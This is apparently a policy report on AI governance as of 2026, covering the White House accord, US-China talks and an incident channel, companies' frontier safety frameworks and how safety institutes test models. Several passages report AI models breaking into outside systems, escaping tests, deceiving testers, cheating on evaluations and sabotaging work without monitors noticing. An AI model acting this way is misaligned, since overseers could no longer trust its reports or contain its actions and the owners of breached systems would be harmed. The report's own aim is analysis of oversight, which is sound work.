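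At home, the administration began by removing rules. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists among its achievements scrapping the previous administration's AI policies and issuing a December 2025 executive order against "varying State laws". On 2 June 2026 Trump signed another order, which led to a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, but the government kept the framework confidential. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump on 9 September to publish it. Kratsios had a point that his government was testing models, but other countries can hardly rely on a review whose rules they have not seen.

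### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is a voluntary commitment with four layers of control:

1. Each company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
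3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

In the first layer, the companies also promised to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). This promise directly addresses the summer's break-ins. The accord also covers Google, Meta and xAI, which did not sign the Paris Call six weeks later.

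The accord has no common auditor and no single testing method, as Business Standard noted in *US AI accord*. Each company can presumably choose its own evaluator, and two evaluators may reach different conclusions about similar models. The evaluator reports to the board, and none of the four layers requires the company to publish the findings or send them to the government. The accord also has no capability thresholds. At Seoul, the companies promised to stop work on a model they could not make safe enough, but the accord does not repeat that promise. If an auditor found serious faults, the company could keep training the model while it looked for a fix.

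The signatories to the accord wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. That is a larger concession than Trump's UN speech would suggest, although the accord does not oblige Congress or the president to act on it.

In September, Trump called fears of an AI takeover a "hoax". His language softened after Democrats won a sweeping victory in the midterm elections. "I don't mind guardrails," he told CBS's *60 Minutes* in November. He said he was willing to work with Democrats on safeguards but did not want rules that would leave the United States in "a deep second position" behind China. The Indian Express observed in *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed* that it remained unclear how far he would go.

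### The race with China

The administration's main argument against regulation is that it would hand the lead to China. The White House's social media account summarised the UN speech as "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" The reasoning is that the leading country will gain a large economic and military advantage, and that rules would slow American developers while Chinese developers would not slow down in return. "China has no guardrails, by the way," Trump told CBS, according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*.

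The argument is fairly convincing against a pause by the United States alone. The lab employees who appealed to Washington in July had made the same point about companies, and they concluded that governments should coordinate. A race gives both sides a reason to coordinate if each fears what the other might build in a hurry.

This argument is much less convincing against modest rules. Trump himself says the United States is ahead "by a lot", and a few weeks of outside testing would not erase that lead. Some rules, such as security requirements, would even protect it, because a Chinese competitor can steal in an afternoon what took years to develop if a lab guards its weights poorly.

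Trump is also wrong that China has no guardrails. Since August 2023, China has had binding rules for companies that offer generative AI to the public, and a service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment. But these rules are mostly about political content and social order, so they are poor evidence that Beijing could stop a Chinese lab from losing control of a model.

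Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, makes the argument more carefully. He said American labs needed to stay ahead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Defenders do benefit from having better models than attackers, but being ahead does not protect a country from its own models. In the incidents disclosed over the summer, American models broke into other organisations' systems.

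### Regulatory capture

The administration also argues that AI regulation favours the companies already on top. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry comes to shape the rules meant to restrain it. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear. He blamed the company for a rush of state laws that he said was damaging start-ups. J.D. Vance had warned in Paris that restrictions would benefit incumbents.

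The danger is real in many industries. A company with thousands of employees can hire a compliance department, but a start-up with 12 people may have to give up. Incumbents can also ask for tests that suit their own methods. Altman and Amodei told the Security Council that no single actor should dominate AI, but a rule that only their companies could afford to follow would push the market towards being dominated by a few.

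Lawmakers can avoid much of this by applying rules only to the largest developers. California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A start-up that adapts an existing model for dentists would be far below that level. Letting people outside the industry help write the rules would also reduce the danger.

The risk of capture is also a reason to worry about the administration's own approach. Under the accord, the participating companies will meet regularly to set safety standards and best practices, but the text gives no role to smaller competitors or the public. If incumbents can shape a law in their favour under the scrutiny of legislators and courts, they can surely do the same with standards they write themselves.

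### China's case for a UN-based system

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, about two weeks before the Bletchley summit. The initiative remains the basis of China's position. It calls for familiar safety measures, such as testing systems according to their level of risk and keeping AI under human control. It also says that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, and it supports UN discussions about an international institution to govern the technology.

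In July 2025 the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, tentatively based in Shanghai. He said a few countries and companies held most of the key resources, and that AI might become exclusive to them. China offered to share its experience and products, particularly with the Global South.

The Center on International Cooperation wrote that the United States and China spoke from opposite positions at the Security Council in September 2026. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reported that China did not oppose international oversight within the UN. The next day Xi said at the White House that the two countries had "the capability and responsibility" to manage AI for good and keep it under human control. An American official told the Los Angeles Times that Xi's remarks reflected growing concern in China about whether either government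 could contain the technology.

China's support for oversight seems sincere but limited, and has so far required China to give up little. UN negotiations are slow, and China can veto any binding Security Council decision. It would also have considerable influence over a new organisation based in Shanghai. Beijing has not explained what "human control" would require of a Chinese lab, or offered to let foreign inspectors check compliance. Until it does, other governments cannot tell how much its support would mean in practice.

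**Open models** are part of China's appeal to poorer countries. At Bletchley Park, the vice minister Wu Zhaohui called for developers to release AI technologies as open source, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have since released the weights of many strong models. These releases give other governments an alternative to American suppliers, let independent researchers study the models, and bring China customers and influence. But nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, so the policy is hard to reconcile with keeping AI always under human control.

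China objects most to **blocs**. In the 2023 initiative, it opposed drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries' development of AI, along with technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures". The last phrase is aimed at American restrictions on chip exports. In Washington, Xi told Trump that the two countries should use their own strengths rather than guard against each other, as The Korea Times reported in *Xi says US, China reach new trade arrangement during summit with Trump* (2026).

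This also helps to explain why China has shown no interest in slowing down. If both countries froze development today, the United States would keep its lead, so Chinese leaders can see a call to slow down as an attempt to make that lead permanent. China would probably want something in exchange, such as easier access to chips, which the United States is very unlikely to give.

Shortly before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was "China's position also". Xi sounded more worried than Trump in public, but he did not propose any limit on development either, so Trump may have been right about China's position on that point.

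### From nuclear weapons to the September dialogue

The two governments reached their first substantial understanding on AI before Trump returned to office. Officials held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, at a meeting in Lima, Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this point in their official accounts of the meeting.

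The understanding has no verification, and neither country was known to be planning to let software launch a nuclear war. It still set a useful precedent, because the two leaders found a narrow decision that neither wanted to automate and described it in the same way. Even an unverified statement may also help a little by easing each side's fear that the other has automated its launch decisions, a fear that could encourage a country to automate its own.

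At the Washington summit of 24 September 2026, the United States and China created a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The next exchange is due by November. The two countries also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) that both governments confirmed the channel, along with faster work on military crisis communications.

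The two governments' accounts differed over what to call AI. The White House claimed that both sides had agreed to say "super intelligence", but China's statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", and Chinese state media kept writing "artificial intelligence". The difference is trivial in itself, but it shows how easily each government can describe the same meeting in terms the other has not adopted.

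Kratsios quickly set a limit on the dialogue, writing that the United States was committed to talking but that the talks must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

Bessent described a more practical agenda on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, as The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Rivals should be able to share some of this. For instance, a method for keeping an agent off the internet during a test reveals little about how to build a stronger model, and each country is safer if the other uses it.

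### Two accounts of the Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI. In it, Xi called on both countries to strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The account doesn't mention guardrails or military uses of AI.

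The American account came from interviews. The United States had not yet published a statement on the talks when The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* appeared. HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ*, based on a Reuters report, says Trump told NBC that he and Xi had agreed it was good to have guardrails, at least on a minimum basis. When the interviewer asked what that meant, Trump replied that they had not discussed definitions.

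Bessent was more specific, telling the business channel CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same interview he gave a narrower version, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, 24 September | A "Super Intelligence" dialogue, with an exchange by November; an incident channel; agreement on the new name | An "AI" dialogue on risks and benefits; an incident channel; joint work against misuse; AI always under human control |
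| Shenzhen, 19 November | Trump: guardrails are good, at least on a minimum basis. Bessent: humans must be involved in military decisions | Xi's call to coordinate on safety risks and keep AI under human control; nothing on guardrails or military AI |

Both countries' accounts included the 2024 nuclear understanding, but only American officials have reported the military agreement. China's silence does not prove that Bessent was wrong, because governments often leave things out of these summaries. For now, other governments should treat the agreement as a claim that China has not contradicted rather than a settled commitment.

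Even if China confirms it, Bessent's two versions differ greatly. "Any military decisions" would cover a drone that picks its own target. "Major military operation" might cover only the decision to launch an attack, so a general could approve one in the morning and leave software to choose hundreds of targets during the day. It is also unclear whether a cyberattack would count. The nuclear understanding avoids most of these problems because it covers one rare decision that very few people can make.

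### Tighter chip controls in the same week

On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on advanced chips. Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips had been able to rent time on them over the internet, including in data centres outside China. The new rules restrict this remote access. Global Times (2026) reported that China's foreign and commerce ministries objected and that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, remained the most advanced that China could buy under licence.

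Supporters of the controls argue that training a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips, so limiting China's supply preserves the American lead. They add that a longer lead would give American developers more time to work on safety, though the developers might not use it that way. The controls also encourage China to make its own chips. If it succeeds, a future agreement based on counting chips would be harder to verify, because inspectors could no longer rely on the sales records of a few foreign suppliers.

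The two presidents met and discussed AI despite the restrictions. Bessent maintained that competition would not affect the military understanding. Still, when Washington cuts off China's access to chips, Chinese officials have some reason to wonder how much to reveal about an accident at a Chinese lab.

### What an incident channel can and cannot do

An incident channel is an agreed line for warning another government about a serious AI incident. Its main use is to prevent one government from mistaking an accident for an attack. People have compared it to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis.

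Suppose an American lab's AI agents escape a test and break into a Chinese power company's computers, and Chinese investigators trace the intrusion to servers in the United States. It would look a lot like a state cyberattack, and the Chinese government might retaliate within hours. The American side could promptly send a message explaining that the intrusion was an accident, which addresses to block and what the lab was doing to stop it. The US government would want the same information if a Chinese system caused trouble in America.

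The message helps only if the lab notices the incident and tells its government, officials decide to send a warning even if it is embarrassing, and the officials who receive it believe it. Labs are a weak point because the White House accord's four layers do not require a company to report an incident to the government. Convincing the recipients may be harder still, since a government that had ordered an attack could use the channel to call it an accident.

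A channel also does not guarantee that the other government will answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, according to the Pentagon. Aalok Mehta of the think tank CSIS told the Los Angeles Times that an AI hotline's usefulness would depend on who staffed it and how much each government prioritised it.

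A channel also does not prevent an incident or slow the development of more dangerous models. It might not help at all if a model had copied itself across computers in 40 countries, because messages between two governments would then be a small part of the response.

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that the September announcement left it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The United States had proposed alerts for incidents that threatened national security. This would cover an attack on a power grid, but perhaps not a lab's discovery that its model had been deceiving testers for months, which may be more important to report.

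Outsiders could look for a few early signs that the channel works. The two governments could publish a shared definition of an incident and name the offices responsible, staffed at all hours. They could hold regular exercises using an invented incident and report how long each side took to reply. The United States could also require its labs to report serious incidents within about a day, because it can only pass on incidents it knows about.

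The next break-in that crosses the Pacific will test the channel. If it works, the affected government will learn of the break-in through it in time to limit the damage, rather than from a company's blog post weeks later. Much of the evidence may stay secret, but the governments could at least publish how many alerts they exchanged each year and how quickly the other side responded.

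## Have governments and companies kept the promises made at the summits?

Companies have kept their promises to publish safety plans better than their promises to halt dangerous work. Twelve of the 20 companies that joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments have published a safety framework, but several of the largest have since loosened their pledges to stop. Governments have not produced the shared risk thresholds that ministers discussed in Seoul, and Britain has not passed the AI law its government promised. Government testers now examine some models before release, usually because the developer chose to let them. The European Union and a few American states have passed binding rules, most of which would probably exist without the summits.

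### How many companies published a framework?

The companies that signed at Seoul had to publish a framework for handling severe risks by the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. In September 2024 only four companies had one, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024). A month after the deadline twelve did, according to the March edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

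Ten of those twelve companies were among the 16 original signatories, and Magic and Nvidia joined later. An early copy of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists xAI's document as a draft, so at most ten of the original 16 met the deadline, even counting xAI's unfinished framework.

The total was still twelve in December 2025. METR lists six signatories that have published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM has only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covers AI that runs on devices such as phones. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also counted eight of the 20 signatories as not having kept the promise, including all three Chinese companies.

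Some of the companies that haven't published a framework may have little to put in one. Inflection AI, for example, had lost most of its staff to Microsoft two months before it signed. That doesn't excuse Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai), which are still building strong models. Neither had published a framework when reviewers checked in mid-2026.

The deadline seems to have prompted the other companies to produce frameworks. The number of frameworks tripled in about six months, and a company that had signed in front of two governments would have been embarrassed to arrive in Paris without one.

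### What graders found

A company could meet the deadline with a nearly empty document, so several groups have examined what the frameworks contain. In December 2025, METR compared the twelve frameworks without grading them. Researchers at SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored the same twelve companies' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies on their safety practices more broadly. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checks whether companies kept an earlier set of promises that American officials obtained in 2023 and 2024.

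| Study | What it covers | Method | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | 12 frameworks | Notes which of nine common elements each one contains | 9 have conditions for halting deployment; 8 for halting development |
| *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* | 12 frameworks | 65 weighted criteria, each scored from 0 to 100% | Median 18%; range 8% to 34% |
| Future of Life Institute | 9 companies | 37 indicators, graded by seven outside experts | Best grade C+; three companies failed |
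| Wang and colleagues | 16 companies | 30 yes-or-no indicators | Average 53%; range 13% to 83% |

METR's comparison is the most useful for checking Clause IV of the Seoul commitments, under which a company must not develop or deploy a model whose risks it cannot keep below its thresholds. Only six of the twelve frameworks contained conditions for halting both development and deployment: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. These six companies are fewer than a third of the 20 signatories. The frameworks from Naver, Cohere and Nvidia had no capability thresholds. But METR recorded only whether an element was present, so a firm promise and a heavily qualified one count the same.

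The SaferAI researchers tried to measure that difference. They took their criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will". Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, OpenAI second with 33 and Cohere last with 8. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. None had a real process for finding dangers that were not already on its list.

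AI safety is much younger than aviation safety, and the researchers acknowledged that their standard was an aspiration. But they also calculated that a company would score 54 per cent, three times the median, if it copied the best practice among the twelve companies on each point. The field's immaturity therefore explains only part of the gap.

These scores measure documents, so they may underrate a careful company that writes little down or overrate a careless one that writes well. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, but it released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which a developer reports a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. The researchers disclosed that SaferAI had helped G42 write the framework that came third.

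The Future of Life Institute's reviewers assessed companies' conduct as well as their documents, using public evidence and a survey of the companies up to 3 June 2026. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reported that Anthropic received 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Grades for safety frameworks alone ranged from B- to F. No company did better than D+ on existential safety, which covers preparations for controlling AI far more capable than today's.

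The index reflects opinion as well as evidence. The institute organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, its reviewers could weight the evidence as they liked, and it keeps their individual grades confidential. The index also grades DeepSeek and Alibaba, which never signed the Seoul commitments, so a poor grade does not prove that a company broke a promise.

Wang and colleagues' study of the White House commitments also indirectly tests the promises made at Seoul, because the existing good practices that companies affirmed there cover the same eight subjects, from attacking their own models to protecting model weights. The study gave a company a point only if its own public documents up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised. OpenAI scored 83 per cent, and Apple, which had joined the commitments only in July 2024, scored 13 per cent. Companies did worst on protecting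 model weights, where they averaged 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A zero in that study means the researchers found no proof, and a lab has good reasons not to publish details of its defences that could help thieves. Conversely, a high score may reward things a company would have done anyway. OpenAI's scores of 83 per cent in that study and 33 per cent from SaferAI are compatible, because Wang and colleagues asked whether OpenAI had shown some evidence of keeping a loosely worded promise, while SaferAI compared its plans with those of industries that have had decades of accidents to learn from.

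### Google's late model card

In August 2025, 60 members of the British Parliament signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments and calling this a breach of trust. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March without a model card. It published a short card about three weeks later and more detail at the end of April. Google replied to the letter that it was meeting its commitments and that the model had gone through thorough safety checks. It had described the March release as experimental.

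The commitments require "public transparency" about how a company carries them out but set no deadline, so Google could publish late without clearly breaking them. The critics were still right about the purpose of the promise, because people were already using the model while outsiders could not see what the safety tests had found. Labeling the model "experimental" did not reduce any danger.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

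Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. For more than two years, the policy's central promise was to pause if a model's abilities exceeded what the company's safeguards could handle. Anthropic dropped this promise in version 3.0, issued in February 2026, which does not commit the company to pausing when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic has revised the policy several times since, and version 3.4 is listed first in METR's *Published company policies*.

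The argument for the change is the same one lab employees made to the US government in July, that a company achieves little by stopping alone. If Anthropic believed it would not stop while its rivals carried on, it was more honest to say so than to leave the old promise in place.

But every company can reason this way at the same time. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some companies had made theirs depend on what competitors do. If each lab loosens its limits when another does, one careless developer can lead all the rest to loosen theirs. Axios, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), interpreted the findings to mean that the voluntary system had begun to weaken before governments had anything lasting to replace it.

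Clause IV makes no exception for a company whose rivals are close behind. Anthropic's new policy is therefore hard to reconcile with what it signed in Seoul, even though the commitments let a company's approach "evolve" if it explains why in public. Anthropic has not clearly broken the clause in practice, because to do so it would have to go ahead with a model whose risks it had judged to be above its own threshold. But the four companies that the institute criticised were among the six whose frameworks covered halting both development and deployment. The other two, G42 and Microsoft, are not among the leading developers of frontier models.

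### A test of Clause IV: GPT-6 Astra

In August 2026 a model came close to the kind of threshold that the Seoul commitments were written for. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. At that level, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

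On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached a critical level of cyber capability. OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements and let the rest continue. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as slowing development until the right safeguards were in place.

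Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, for its latest models intended for release. The company's largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI later explained that the pause had followed the break-in at Hugging Face by a different model, so the pause was not simply a response to Astra's abilities.

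OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was Critical and announced that its safeguards were good enough for release. In tests led by experts, the model had broken out of a well-defended web browser and taken full control of a well-defended operating system. OpenAI released it two days after the post. At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cyber abilities, and the extra safeguards could also interrupt ordinary users' work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

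OpenAI kept Clause IV of the Seoul promise as it is worded. It had set a threshold in advance, checked its model against it, told the public and delayed some of the work. The clause lets the company assess whether its safeguards are enough, and OpenAI judged that they were.

Whether OpenAI followed its own rule is harder to judge. Its framework uses the word "halt", but the company never announced a complete halt to Astra's development. It could answer that it had not yet concluded that the model was Critical while work continued in August, and that it had stricter controls ready by the time it reached that conclusion. This is a reasonable reading, but it lets a company avoid the strictest part of its rule for as long as it is unsure whether a model is Critical.

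Nobody outside OpenAI can determine whether the remaining risk was tolerable, but some of the published evidence is encouraging. OpenAI gave Astra very hard hacking tasks in a simulated environment, with tempting targets nearby that it was not supposed to attack. Astra never went after those targets, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, did so in 56 per cent of tests.

Other evidence is less comforting. When testers tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden cyber help, it refused 91.5 per cent of the time, leaving OpenAI's filters and monitors to catch about one attempt in 12. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also acknowledges that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling the written reasoning that monitors read. When testers instructed it to, Astra could sometimes carry out sabotage without the monitors detecting it.

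Whether these results are good enough depends on how much risk is acceptable, and OpenAI gave no threshold in any of its announcements. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argued when the framework came out that it "isn't much of a commitment" because it does not specify how sure the company must be that its safeguards work. The framework also lets OpenAI's leaders reject the recommendations of its internal safety group, subject to oversight by a committee of the board. The clause is therefore too loose to settle the most important question, whether the results were good enough. Another company could have refused to release the model based on the same results and also have complied.

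The threshold still had some effect. OpenAI accepted delays and tightened its security, and it estimates that monitoring now adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers. Before the summer, it had not monitored every training run in which a model could use tools. Without a threshold, a company might have done all this later or not at all.

OpenAI is also rewriting the framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August. OpenAI says it wants to cover training better, and it has good reason to after the summer's events. But it is changing the rules just as its models reach the highest level, so it should expect outsiders to compare the two versions line by line.

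### What became of the governments' promises?

**Shared risk thresholds.** Ministers at Seoul hoped to develop proposals on severe-risk thresholds, but neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi declaration contains them. The ministers committed to so little that it is hard to say they broke a promise. Still, they have not delivered the shared thresholds that the British government advertised.

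The nearest substitute is in the code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act. According to the text METR reproduces, companies that sign the code must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one their model has not yet reached. The companies still set those levels themselves, as they did under the Seoul commitments.

**Britain's AI bill.** Before the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, and the government repeated the plan in the King's Speech that July. Ministers later said the bill would make companies' voluntary agreements on testing legally binding and make the AI Safety Institute independent of government. This would have fixed the main weakness of what Britain negotiated at Bletchley Park. By September 2026, the government had not introduced the bill.

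The delay weakens Andy Burnham's position as he seeks a G20 compact. Britain is asking other countries to agree that independent experts should be able to check AI developers, yet no British law requires developers to allow these checks. Such a law would show other governments what the four guardrails mean in practice. A government that waits for an international agreement can argue that rules in one country would drive companies elsewhere, but Google DeepMind is already in London.

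The promised testing of models before release started slowly but has since gone better. By the end of 2024, the British and American institutes had jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. In August 2026, OpenAI said it would work with government agencies to test Astra.

Developers can still decline to share their models for testing, or decide when to share them. Google shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the British institute only after the model's release in March 2025, which was one of the parliamentarians' complaints. Neither the British nor the US government can require a developer to hand over a model or delay a launch over bad test results, and the voluntary White House accord did not change this.

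### How much does binding law owe to the summits?

The EU has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Developers of models that pose systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce the risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents, run its own tests on a model and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

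These powers come close to the "gates" that participants discussed at Bletchley, except that developers do not need permission before launching a model. The summits deserve little credit for these powers. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than two years before Bletchley, and European lawmakers were already debating how to cover general-purpose models before the 2023 warnings. They agreed the final terms in December 2023, five weeks after the summit. However, the warnings may well have helped those who wanted strict rules for the most capable models.

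**California's** SB 53, in force since January 2026, draws more on the voluntary system. It requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must explain how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk, much as the Seoul commitments do. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. Breaking a promise to "halt further development" could therefore lead to a fine as well as harm a company's reputation, although SaferAI's researchers note that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation.

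METR had proposed such frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had one by the time of the Seoul summit or within days of it. The summit spread the idea by persuading companies such as Amazon and Microsoft to write their own, which made it harder for the industry to tell legislators that requiring them was unworkable.

**New York's** similar law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours. **Illinois** has also legislated on frontier AI. State legislators passed these laws without action from Congress and despite the Trump administration's opposition.

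California's approach is weak because each company writes the rule it has to follow. A company can loosen its legal duty by loosening its framework, as long as it publishes the change with a justification. It can also keep the legal document separate from its public promises, as Anthropic did in December 2025 when it issued a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. SaferAI's researchers judged the voluntary policy more comprehensive. A fine of $1 million is also unlikely to change the plans of a company that spends billions on training.

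California's SB 53 covers the danger from unreleased models more clearly than European law does. The EU's duties apply to developers that put a model on the European market, but the model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased. Under SB 53, a company's framework must also cover the models it uses internally. A California regulator could therefore ask what a lab had promised to do about an unreleased model, and whether it had done it.

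## Who tells leaders what AI can do, and how good is the advice?

Leaders learn what AI can do mainly from four sources: a scientific report that governments commissioned at Bletchley Park, state institutes that test models, a UN panel of scientists, and the AI companies themselves. The companies know the most and find out first, but they are also selling the product. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) offers the best mix of inside knowledge and independence, although it sees unreleased models only because companies let it. The scientific report and the UN panel are the most careful about uncertainty, but they usually rely on evidence that is months old.

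Little of this reaches a head of government directly. Officials and advisers summarize it first, often cutting the doubts before anything else, and a 150-page report may arrive as one page in a briefing folder.

### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at Bletchley backed a shared scientific report on advanced AI, led by Yoshua Bengio. His team published an interim version just before the Seoul summit in May 2024 and the first full edition before the Paris summit, in January 2025. Two shorter "key updates" followed that autumn because the models were changing too quickly for a yearly report. The second full edition came out on 3 February 2026, about two weeks before the New Delhi summit.

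The second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), states that its team of more than 30 writers had full control over its content. Twenty-nine countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN each nominated an expert to an advisory panel, which gave technical feedback on the draft. Australia nominated Liming Zhu of CSIRO, the national science agency, according to its Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Civil society groups and companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI also commented, but the writers decided which comments to accept.

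Governments approve the summaries of the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, line by line, which is slow and lets diplomats soften the wording. Bengio's team avoids that problem, but no government has committed itself to the findings, so leaders can easily ignore them, as they did in the Paris statement. China nominated an expert for the 2026 edition of the team's report. The United States did not, although many American academics took part.

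Bengio and colleagues reported that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release. Several companies had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues also judged that current systems lacked the abilities to pose a risk of humans losing control of them, but were improving in relevant areas, such as working without supervision.

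The writers show the size of disagreements where they can. For example, they cite a pilot study that asked forecasters how likely it was that AI would soon squeeze six years of AI progress into two. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a median of 20 per cent, and "superforecasters", generalists with a strong record of prediction, gave 8 per cent. The superforecasters' figure rose to 18 per cent if they assumed that AI could beat human researchers on month-long projects. A minister can learn from this that much of the disagreement was about whether AI would become that good at research, and less about what would happen if it did.

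Where the writers have no such numbers, they describe scenarios and list the missing evidence. Their four scenarios for 2030, developed with the OECD, range from stagnation to faster progress than today's. They say experts disagree about which is most likely.

### How a safety institute tests a model

Unlike the scientific reports, a safety institute can test models that haven't been released to the public. AISI usually gets access through the developer's own servers. Ideally, the developer also provides a version with some safeguards switched off, because a model that refuses a request may still be able to carry it out, and a thief or a clever user might get around the refusal.

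Testers then ask the model large sets of questions that a computer can mark. These tests are quick but reveal little about what the model can do as an agent, so the next ones are practical. In a "capture the flag" exercise, the model has to break into a protected computer and find a hidden piece of text. In a longer simulation, it has to attack a whole practice network, where each step depends on the one before. Other specialists try to trick the model into giving help it is supposed to refuse, or check whether it would sabotage research it was asked to do.

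Finally, testers read the record of what the model did, because a high score may be misleading if the model found the answers instead of solving the problem. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber ability.

A low score can also mislead if testers gave the model too little computing power. AISI warned that developers and policymakers who rely on cheap tests may underestimate a model, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). This is a problem for small countries that hope to set up an institute on a modest budget.

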